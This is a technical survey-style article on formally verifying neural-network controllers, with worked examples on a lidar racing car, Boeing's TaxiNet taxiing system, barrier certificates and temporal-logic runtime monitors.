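The team tested the twelve networks with 21 rays in a real hallway of the same dimensions, with ten runs of seven seconds each. The hallway had reflective surfaces, and when one reflects a ray, the lidar reads as if there were no wall in that direction. The team first did the runs with most of these surfaces covered, then repeated them with the surfaces uncovered.

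| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 DDPG networks proved safe | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 DDPG networks without a proof | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 TD3 networks proved safe | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 TD3 network without a proof | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One of the networks that Verisig had proved safe crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces uncovered. The crashes are an example of a model gap and don't contradict the proof, which assumes that every ray measures the true distance.

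When the hallway's surfaces were covered, the model fitted fairly well, but networks with a proof did hardly better (64 of 70 runs without a crash) than networks without one (45 of 50). Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in this setting, but the counts support a weaker conclusion. A missing proof often meant only that the tool had run out of time.

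The difficulty of the proof may be more informative. A network that needs smaller pieces tends to react more strongly to small changes in its input. With the surfaces uncovered, the networks that Verisig proved safe with 0.5-centimetre pieces avoided a crash in 45 of 50 runs, while those that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces avoided one in only 2 of 20. However, all the networks in the first group were trained with TD3 and both in the second with DDPG, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

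When the team removed five rays near the corner in simulation, similar crashes occurred. The network that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe in 24% of the simulated runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two TD3 networks. The team could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) returns to the same type of car and examines the risk that a controller that does well in simulation will crash the real car.

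### Reaching a goal without hitting anything

The same sets can express a mission-success claim. Let R(t) be the computed set at time t, O the obstacle and G the goal region. The car reaches its goal at time T without hitting the obstacle if

R(t) ∩ O = ∅ for all t from 0 to T, and R(T) ⊆ G

The first condition requires the whole set to stay clear of the obstacle, and the second requires it to lie inside the goal. If R(t) meets both conditions, so does every state the car can really be in, because R(t) contains all of those states.

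Verisig's first test case was Mountain Car, a standard learning task in which a car with a weak engine must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Ivanov and colleagues split the starting positions into 13 pieces. They proved that from any start in 12 of these pieces, the car reaches the top in at most 112 steps with a score of at least 90. In the last piece, they found a starting position from which the car scores 88.

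For longer drives, one can divide the route into segments. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for a simplified racing car on a grid. Failing to reach the end of a track segment within 30 steps counts as an error. The paper shows that the controller can drive any sequence of segments safely, provided that the learned component makes no mistakes.

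A step-by-step calculation can also give a proof for unlimited time, like the one for the highway car. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) check whether the set of reachable states at one step lies entirely inside the set at the step before. If it does, later steps add no new states.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing the sets step by step. It is a function h that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

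- h ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h < 0 in every unsafe state.
- h′ + α(h) ≥ 0 wherever h ≥ 0.

Here h′ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition allows h to fall while it is positive, but not once it reaches zero. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore never enters an unsafe state.

Suppose the braking car from the hand calculation adjusts its brakes continuously, so that p′ = v and v′ = −v/4. There is an obstacle at 90 metres. A suitable function is h = 90 − p − 4v. At the start, h is at least 90 − 1 − 80 = 9. Beyond the obstacle, p > 90 and v is not negative, so h < 0. The third condition also holds, because h′ = −v + 4·(v/4) = 0. This proves that the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

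The hard part is finding h. Researchers often train a neural network to serve as h, then use a verifier such as α,β-CROWN to check the conditions. If the verifier finds a state that violates them, the researchers add that state to the training data and train again.

Checking every state takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with four variables has 100 million points to check, but a single run passes close to very few of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore checks the certificate during operation. At each reading, a monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach in the near future, and a verifier checks the conditions only there. If the check fails, the monitor warns early enough for a fallback to start.

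If a vehicle needs 3 seconds to stop and the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must look 3.2 seconds ahead. The extra 0.2 seconds cover the current check and the wait until the next one finishes. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the monitor warns in time if every check finishes before the next reading. They tested it on a task in which one satellite approaches another. The monitor needs a correct bound on how the system can move, but it doesn't need access to the controller.

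### Where the tools stand

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, compares tools that analyse neural networks in the closed loop. In 2026, four tools worked on 12 problems. The table gives times for some of the proofs reported in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
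| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | no proof |
| Same task, training on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Drone reaches and holds its altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | no proof |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | no proof | – | – | no proof |

The robot's task is a mission-success claim of the kind described above, with the obstacle on the direct line to the goal. Training on sets of states cut CORA's time from almost seven minutes to about two seconds. The spacecraft behaves well in simulations, but the docking problem remains unsolved because the computed sets grow too large.

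The networks are still small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The previous competition had the same problems and five tools, and its results, reported in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), were nearly the same. The main improvement since then is in speed. JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

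The tools also gave different results for a single pendulum. Three of them proved that the controller meets its specification when it acts 20 times a second. Immrax models the controller as acting continuously, and in that model the same network fails to meet the specification.

Other recent work aims to compute tighter sets. A Taylor polynomial is accurate near the centre of a set but can be useless further out. For example, the polynomial for the sigmoid, ½ + x/4 − x³/48, gives 0.17 at x = 4, where the true value is 0.98. Adding the next term gives 2.30, which is even less accurate, because the series only converges for x between −π and π. For a sigmoid ten times as steep, which a controller might use to switch between modes, the series only converges between −π/10 and π/10.

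Xie and Alanwar's *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function across the whole set. For one test function, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. The Chebyshev version could also prove some claims that the Taylor version could not settle. The method makes no difference when the equations are already polynomial. The proofs cover motion computed in discrete time steps, and extending them to continuous motion requires a further error bound.

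Shen and Chou accept simpler polynomials in exchange for speed. Their tool, DiffReach, runs on graphics processors and is fast enough for a robot to compute reachable sets while it plans its next movements. They used it on a real robot that pushes objects and tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails because the controller is unsafe, blocking the controller's last action before the crash may be too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from an obstacle, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so no action can prevent the crash. One second earlier the car was 50 metres away and could have stopped, so the controller's decision at that point is the one to change.

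ReachECO, the method by Kresse and colleagues, searches for such decisions automatically. When the forward analysis reaches an unsafe state, it tries other actions at that step. If none of them is safe, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer, and so on, back to the start if necessary. After each repair it recomputes the reachable sets, because the new action leads to different states.

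The method works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. A repair changes the action in selected cells and leaves the others unchanged, whereas retraining a network could introduce new failures elsewhere. Fixing different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so the method must find a combination of changes that fixes them all.

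Kresse and colleagues proved that the search always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. They used it to repair controllers for cruise control, docking and a car moving in two dimensions. If the search finds no repair, a safe controller may still exist, because the computed sets include states that the real system can't reach.

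## An aircraft steered by camera on a taxiway

In the racing car study, a formula gave the lidar's readings from the car's position. No such formula exists for a camera. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line, has become a common test case for vehicles that steer by camera. A camera on the right wing photographs the pavement ahead, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's offset from the line and its heading relative to it. A conventional controller then sets the steering. Researchers have analysed TaxiNet with simulators, state machines, probabilities and artificial images, and each analysis rests on a different assumption about what the camera will see.

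### The steering law and the missing formula

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. Two numbers describe its state: the offset p from the centre line in metres, and the heading error θ. From each image the network produces estimates p̂ and θ̂, and the controller sets the steering angle φ, in degrees, to

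φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

The aircraft then moves in steps of Δt = 0.05 seconds:

p ← p + vΔt·sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt·tan φ

Here v is the speed and L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres to the right of the line and parallel to it. With perfect estimates, φ is −3.7 degrees, and after one second at that angle the nose points 3.7 degrees to the left. The heading term now offsets part of the turn, so the next steering angle is only about −2 degrees and the aircraft approaches the line gradually instead of swinging across it.

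Errors in the estimates shift the position where the aircraft settles. If the network always reads the heading 5 degrees too far to the right, an aircraft moving parallel to the line has φ = 0 only when 0.74p + 0.44·5 = 0, which puts it about 3 metres to the left of the line.

The estimates are also purely relative. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which treats TaxiNet as the baseline for this kind of work, points out that they don't give the aircraft's position on the airport. The controller therefore can't detect when the aircraft is approaching a junction.

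To verify the closed loop, a tool needs the set of images the camera could produce at, say, p = 3 and θ = 5. That set covers all light and weather conditions, as well as tyre marks, faded paint and shadows, and no one has defined it in terms of pixels.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A flight simulator can draw the images instead. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, connected TaxiNet to the simulator X-Plane and used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches a range of conditions for failures. Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of LTL, this is □(|p| ≤ 1.5). Many tests started up to 8 metres off the line, so the team used a weaker rule for them:

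◇[0,10] □(|p| ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second run.

VerifAI gives each run a score called its robustness, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if the run breaks it. For the "always" rule, the score is the smallest value of 1.5 − |p| during the run. A run that strays at most 1.2 metres from the line scores 0.3, and one that strays as far as 4 metres scores −2.5. A search algorithm can use these scores to move towards conditions in which the aircraft does worse.

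The team varied the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft obeyed the weaker rule only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway. Plotting the scores against each condition revealed three causes:

- In the early morning, the light was too dim.
- About 1,450 metres down the runway, another runway crossed it and interrupted the markings. Aircraft that started near this point veered off completely.
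- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. Performance fluctuated from hour to hour, and when the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

The team then repeated the failed runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the rule every time, so the network, not the controller, had caused the failures.

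Retraining helped considerably, even though the new training sets were no larger than the original one.

| Network | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

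The last network still strayed several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained networks on the rest of the runway. The network with the 82% score dropped to 73% after the team trained it further with extra images of the crossing. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and they note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

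Every failure found this way is an actual simulator run, so there are no false alarms. But like any testing, the search can't show that no failures remain. The percentages also depend on the mix of conditions the team chose. The same network would have scored higher on a runway without a crossing.

### What the network has to get right

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models only the controller and the aircraft, without the camera or the network, and computes which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe.

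The model consists of labelled transition systems, which are state machines whose transitions carry the names of actions. When two machines run in parallel, they must perform any action they share at the same time, and they perform all other actions separately. The controller and the aircraft share the steering commands. The estimates can take any value at any time, so the model allows for a network that is arbitrarily wrong.

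In the coarsest version, the offset is left, centre or right, and the heading is left, straight or right. The centre cell extends 2.7 metres to each side of the line. The model enters an error state if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

| Estimate (offset, heading) | Command |
|---|---|
| centre, straight; left, heading right; right, heading left | go straight |
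| left, straight; left, heading left; centre, heading left | turn right |
| right, straight; right, heading right; centre, heading right | turn left |

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, but the network's estimate is "centre, heading left". The controller turns right, and the aircraft moves into the right-hand cell, heading right. If it now goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right again, it exceeds the heading limit. Only a left turn is safe, so the next estimate must be one of the three in the last row, which all lead to that command even though only one is correct. The aircraft can therefore recover from one bad mistake by the network, but not from two in a row.

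Păsăreanu and colleagues' algorithm does this for all sequences. It combines the two machines and hides every action except the estimates and the true positions. Working backwards from the error state, it marks every state from which the network can't prevent an error. It then merges the states that the same sequence of actions can lead to, and treats a merged state as an error if any of its members is one. Finally, it deletes the error state. The remaining machine is the weakest assumption, meaning that it forbids only what it must. The team proved that the whole system is safe exactly when the camera and network together satisfy this assumption.

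The true position isn't available in operation, so they also computed an assumption stated only in terms of the estimates. It is small enough to run as a monitor. In the coarsest version, with three offset cells, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. With 101 offset cells, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft, and took 82 seconds to compute.

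The monitor checks each estimate and aborts at the first forbidden one, so the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway, regardless of the camera, the weather or the network. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a simulator search, but it relies heavily on the model of the aircraft. In that model, each command has exactly one outcome, so the monitor can calculate the true position from the starting position and the commands given since. If a gust of wind pushes a real aircraft into the next cell, the monitor's calculated position will be wrong from then on. Aborting must also be safe, which usually means that the aircraft can stop where it is.

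The assumption that includes true positions also yields requirements for single images. For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand cell and heading right, the network must give one of the three estimates that lead to a left turn. This is easier to satisfy than a requirement to give the correct estimate, and it can be tested on images that don't form a sequence. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was using these requirements to help specify what the network should do.

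### Error rates as a Markov chain

The weakest assumption does not distinguish a network that is nearly always right from one that guesses. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead measured how often TaxiNet makes each mistake and calculated how likely the mistakes are to cause a failure. They used 11,108 images with known positions, supplied by Boeing. The network read the heading as follows:

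| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in the model. The result is a Markov chain, a state machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability that the chain ever reaches an error state.

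A simplified version that ignores the offset has only three states, one for each heading, and can be worked out by hand. The controller turns right when the network outputs "left" and left when it outputs "right". Each turn changes the heading by one cell.

- From **straight**, the aircraft stays straight with probability 0.675. With probability 0.304 the network reads "left", and the controller turns the aircraft to the right. With probability 0.021 it ends up heading left.
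- From **left**, it returns to straight with probability 0.957 and otherwise stays as it is.
- From **right**, it returns to straight with probability 0.516 and stays as it is with probability 0.377. With probability 0.107 the network reads "left", the aircraft turns even further right, and it exceeds the heading limit.

An aircraft that starts straight can't fail at the first decision. It fails at the second with probability 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%. To continue, one multiplies the probability of being in each state by the probabilities of the steps out of it, and adds up the results:

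| Decisions | Straight | Left | Right | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 2.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 1.4% | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 58.4% | 1.3% | 30.2% | 10.0% |

After 30 decisions, the probability of failure is about 65%. These figures describe the simplified model, not a real Cessna, which turns only a few degrees in a second. PRISM does the same kind of calculation for 30 steps of the full model, which has five offset cells and three headings, in less than a tenth of a second.

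The team also tested a guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They derived it from patterns in the network's neurons that had accompanied large errors on other images. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on those the network read the heading correctly 76% of the time, up from 70%. With the rates for the accepted images, the probability of failure within four decisions in the three-state example falls from 10.0% to 3.7%.

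The same kind of chain can be used to calculate how often the monitor built from the weakest assumption would interrupt the aircraft. In the version with three offset cells, the measured rates give a 7.7% probability of an abort at the second decision. Over longer runs, the probability of an abort approaches 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A monitor can make an aircraft with a poor network safe in the model, but the aircraft will rarely finish its journey.

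### What the confidence bounds cover

The error rates are estimates from a limited number of images. The rate of 10.7%, for example, comes from 211 misread images out of 1,972, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9.3% to 12.1%. If the other rates were exact, the probability of failure at the second decision would lie between 2.8% and 3.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to combine the uncertainty in all the rates into one interval for the probability of failure. This was far slower than the calculation without intervals, and they could not compute results for a horizon of more than four steps within two hours.

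Even then, they had to leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data, such as reading "left" as "right". No such mistake occurred in 2,101 images, but by Kalra and Paddock's formula the rate could still be as high as 0.14%. The interval hardly changed in a smaller calculation that included these mistakes.

The intervals cover only the chance variation from having few images. They assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions don't change.

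The chain also treats each reading as independent, although successive images from one aircraft look much alike. Suppose the two misreadings behind the 3.3% figure happened only on sunny afternoons, and that half the images came from such afternoons. On a sunny afternoon both error rates would be twice as high, and the probability of failure at the second decision would be 0.608 × 0.214, or 13%. At other times it would be zero. The average would be 6.5%, twice what the chain gives, although the measured error rates are the same. Assuming independence causes the same problem for repeated images. Ten rejections in a row are extremely unlikely if they are independent, but a shadow that causes one rejection may well cause the next nine.

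### A trained image generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the images. This network is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images for given states while another network is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The team trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, which they reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The version of TaxiNet in this study takes images of that size, whereas the version in the Markov chain study takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels.

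The generator's inputs are the offset, the heading error and two latent variables, which are numbers representing whatever else can change the picture. On this stretch, that is mainly how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a single network that turns these four numbers into estimates of the offset and heading error. The inputs have clear ranges, so an ordinary network verifier can analyse the combined network.

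The team divided the possible offsets and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next, much as in the reachable-set calculations for the racing car.

The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centre line. The safety claim is that an aircraft starting anywhere between them stays on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. The mission-success claim is that the set of reachable cells shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line if the initial heading error is at most 10 degrees. The set then stops changing, so the aircraft remains in that region indefinitely.

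Both claims hold for every image the generator can draw, and a poor generator would make them easier to prove. One of the team's generators drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof that used it would have ignored much of the runway. To detect such faults, the team used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. For the generator they chose, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. A close match doesn't guarantee that TaxiNet gives similar estimates for both images, because small changes to an image can greatly change a network's output. Katz, Corso and colleagues left combining generated images with pixel noise to future work.

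Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, obtained tighter results for the same generator. The earlier calculation, like interval arithmetic, treated the steering angle and the state as unrelated. Cai and colleagues tracked the relationship between them and analysed two control periods at once. The final region around the centre line shrank from 661 cells to 240.

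They also applied the method to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. When the car made 20 decisions per second, 38.7% of the starting cells remained undecided. Reducing the rate to 5 per second made the braking slightly worse but lowered the undecided share to 3.5%. The higher rate leaves more cells undecided because the car often moves less than one cell between decisions, and rounding up to whole cells then exaggerates its movement. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the image generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

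### World models with physical conditions

The latent variables of a GAN have no direct physical meaning, so a proof that covers values from −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather or light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) proposes an image model whose latent variables are physical quantities. In its colour model of the braking car's view, the latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, and a proof over that range covers every height in the model. The proof also allows the sun's height to change arbitrarily from one image to the next, so it doesn't need the Markov chain's assumption of independent errors.

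They compared their models with the earlier GANs on images they had not used to train their own models. The table gives the average pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images.

| Scene | Image model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN of Katz, Corso and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
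| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN of Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

On the taxiing images, the world model did better than the GAN, even though the GAN had an advantage because its training had included the test images. However, Akinwande and colleagues did not use the world model to verify the taxiing system. Their verification results are for the braking car, with 10,000 starting cells.

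For the grey images, they classified every cell and found that 6,536 are safe and 3,464 contain a starting state that leads to a crash. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors. They used Cai and colleagues' GAN, which reproduces the scene poorly, so the complete result is weak evidence about a car with a camera. For colour images they used their own world model. After 550 hours, 4,677 cells were safe, 3,498 were unsafe and 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because the team had not yet analysed them. To make the colour analysis feasible, they replaced the network that estimates the distance with a simpler, less accurate one.

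### Bounding the probability by sampling

To model the camera and the network, sampling needs only a simulator that can run them. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) tested TaxiNet from a single starting state, 5 metres off the centre line with a heading of 10 degrees, and added random noise to every pixel. They required the aircraft to be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing, with a probability of at least 90%.

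They calculated the number of runs from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It states that if

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

then, with confidence 1 − β, the share of N runs that end within any given distance of the line differs from the true probability by at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this gives 381 runs, which took two hours. TaxiNet did not meet the requirement. To include 90% of the runs, the limit had to rise from 1 metre to 1.9. Because ε is 0.1, the inequality guarantees only that the true probability of staying within 1.9 metres is at least 80%.

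Another method takes the largest offset in a smaller sample as the limit. In 126 runs the largest offset was 2.25 metres, which gives 99.9% confidence that at least 90% of all runs end within that distance. The method's formula is conservative, since Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the same confidence after 66 runs.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, so sampling works for networks far too large to verify. But the bound applies only to this starting state and this kind of noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel, unlike a shadow or a patch of worn paint.

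### The next runway

Most of these results depend on images that may not represent other airports, weather or seasons. In Fremont and colleagues' tests, the same network tracked the line well in the late morning but failed early in the day, so error rates measured in late-morning light would have been badly misleading at dawn. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained their generator on data from 200 metres of one runway and left other weather and times of day to future work.

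The weakest assumption avoids this objection because it makes no claim about images. If the network fails in snow, the monitor aborts more often, which leads to failed missions instead of accidents. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, 2024) presents worst-case and probabilistic models of perception as two versions of one method, either of which can stand in for the parts that are too hard to analyse. The worst-case model supports the safety claim, while the probabilistic one helps to estimate how often the aircraft will complete its task.

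Akinwande and colleagues respond by stating explicitly which conditions a proof covers. If it covers every height of the sun but not snow, an operator can see that it doesn't apply in winter. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their image models to a real camera, and that they trained and tested the models only on simulated images.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure whether a model still fits in a new environment. They begin with a Markov model in which each error rate is an interval instead of a single number. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success across all rates within the intervals. The team then collects data in the new environment and calculates the probability that the error rates there also lie within the intervals. This gives a two-level guarantee, such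 as "with 95% confidence, the system succeeds with a probability of at least 99%".

For example, suppose someone has verified TaxiNet on the assumption that it misreads between 9% and 12.5% of "right" images as "left". At a new airport, the network misreads 40 of 200 such images. If all error rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies in the verified interval is below 1%, so the old guarantee no longer applies. If the network misreads only 22 of the 200, the measured rate of 11% is inside the interval, but the probability that the true rate is too is only a little over one half, because 200 images are too few to determine the rate precisely. With 220 misread images out of 2,000, that probability rises to about 98%.

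Peper and colleagues tested this on an artificial navigation task and on a version of Mountain Car in which a network estimates the car's position from images. The method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. They have not applied it to TaxiNet. They summarise the model's fit by the median confidence over all states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Even with a high median, the error rates could be far outside their intervals in almost half of the states, which for an aircraft might include those near the runway's edge. The check also needs images with known positions from every new environment, so at a new airport someone must first record the aircraft's position by other means.

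## Temporal-logic requirements turned into runtime monitors

The monitor for the taxiing aircraft came from a model of the aircraft and its controller. Many requirements instead start as a sentence about behaviour over time, such as "the car stops at a red light". If an engineer writes the sentence in temporal logic, a program can turn it into a monitor. Monitoring is still much rarer than model checking. Azaiez and colleagues found it in 24 of the 181 papers they reviewed, though its use has grown substantially since 2013.

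### Rules that look backwards

*Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses temporal logic to write requirements for systems with neural networks. Each step of a run is a set of events, for example that the network reports a road sign with probability 0.93 in a certain part of the image. The formulas relate these events to one another without referring to neurons.

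Their language is first-order past-time temporal logic. It has two basic operators for time:

- "Previously φ" is true if φ held at the step before.
- "φ since ψ" is true if ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after that one.

"First-order" means that formulas can also contain variables, arithmetic and the quantifiers ∀ and ∃. The operators refer only to the past, so every formula is definitely true or false at each step. A requirement must be true at every step.

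One of the two use cases is a controller that infuses an anaesthetic. The controller must inject more when the drug's concentration is below the range for the required level of sedation, and must inject nothing when it is above that range. Another formula describes how the concentration falls when the infusion stops: x = x′·e^((t′−t)/τ), where x′ is the concentration at the earlier time t′. If τ is 10 minutes, 61% of the drug remains after 5 minutes. The formula for a rising concentration contains an error. As printed, it puts the concentration at its saturation level the moment the infusion starts and then lets it fall back to x′. A monitor built from it would raise alarms even when the pump works properly.

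The other use case, automated valet parking, is more detailed. The driver leaves the car at the entrance, and the car parks itself among pedestrians and other vehicles. Eleven formulas cover object detection, planning and control. For example, the car must keep a set distance from obstacles, reach its parking space by a deadline, and stay within a given distance of its planned path, such as 0.2 metres.

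Only some of these requirements can be monitored while the car is parking itself. One formula requires that for every pedestrian within a given range, the network detects a pedestrian at almost the same position. It quantifies over all pedestrians in range because detecting one of three is not enough. Checking it requires the pedestrians' true positions, so it is useful only in tests.

### A red light, from sentence to formula

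The English version of the traffic-light rule is that if the car is not stopped, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. Bensalem and colleagues' formula is, with brackets added:

∀t₁: (time(t₁) ∧ ¬stopped) → ¬∃t₂: (¬stopped since (red ∧ time(t₂))) ∧ t₁ − t₂ > 1

Here t₁ is the current time and t₂ is the time of an earlier red-light reading. The rule needs a quantifier over t₂ because it compares the time of an earlier event with the current time. If readings came exactly ten times a second, one could count steps with "previously" instead, but cameras and networks don't always deliver readings at fixed intervals.

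Without the brackets around "red ∧ time(t₂)", "since" would apply only to "red", so t₂ would be the current time, the difference would always be zero, and no car could ever break the rule.

The formula also differs from the sentence. It forbids the car from still driving *more* than a second after sensing a red light, which gives the car a second to stop. The sentence forbids driving *within* that second, so a car that is moving when the light first appears can't comply.

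### Running the monitor by hand

To check the formula, the monitor stores the set of times t₂ for which "not stopped since a red light at t₂" is true. At each reading, it computes the new set from the old one:

- If the car is driving, keep the old set. If it is stopped, empty the set.
- If the car senses a red light now, add the current time.

The rule is broken if the car is driving and the set contains a time more than one second ago.

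| Time (s) | Car | Red light sensed | Stored times | Formula | English sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | driving | yes | 0.0 | holds | broken |
| 0.7 | stopped | yes | 0.7 | holds | holds |
| 1.5 | stopped | no | none | holds | holds |
| 2.1 | driving | yes | 2.1 | holds | broken |
| 2.8 | driving | yes | 2.1, 2.8 | holds | broken |
| 3.2 | driving | no | 2.1, 2.8 | broken | broken |

At 0.7 seconds the car has stopped, so the monitor discards the reading from 0.0. At 3.2 seconds the reading from 2.1 is 1.1 seconds old and the car is still driving, so the monitor reports a violation. It never rereads the earlier rows, because the stored set contains all the necessary information from them.

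The same method works for any formula of this kind. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, by Havelund and Roşu, gives it for formulas without variables, where each subformula is either true or false. Their program generates a monitor with two lists of bits, one for the previous step and one for the current step. The monitor updates the smallest subformulas first, then those built from them. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous step. One of their examples has nine subformulas, so its monitor needs 18 bits for these lists, however long the run is.

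Monitors need a convention for the first step, because no state comes before it. Bensalem and colleagues make "previously φ" false at that step, whereas Havelund and Roşu assume that an identical state came before it. The choice can change the verdict. One of the valet-parking formulas allows the detector one miss in X frames by requiring that the X − 1 frames before a miss were all correct. If X is 3 and the only miss is in the second frame, the formula fails under the first convention and holds under the second.

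### Keeping track of many objects

If a rule contains variables, its monitor may have to store data about every object it has observed. The monitor for the red-light rule could keep only the oldest stored time, but a rule about each pedestrian needs an entry for each pedestrian. *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* explains that memory use can then grow without limit during a run.

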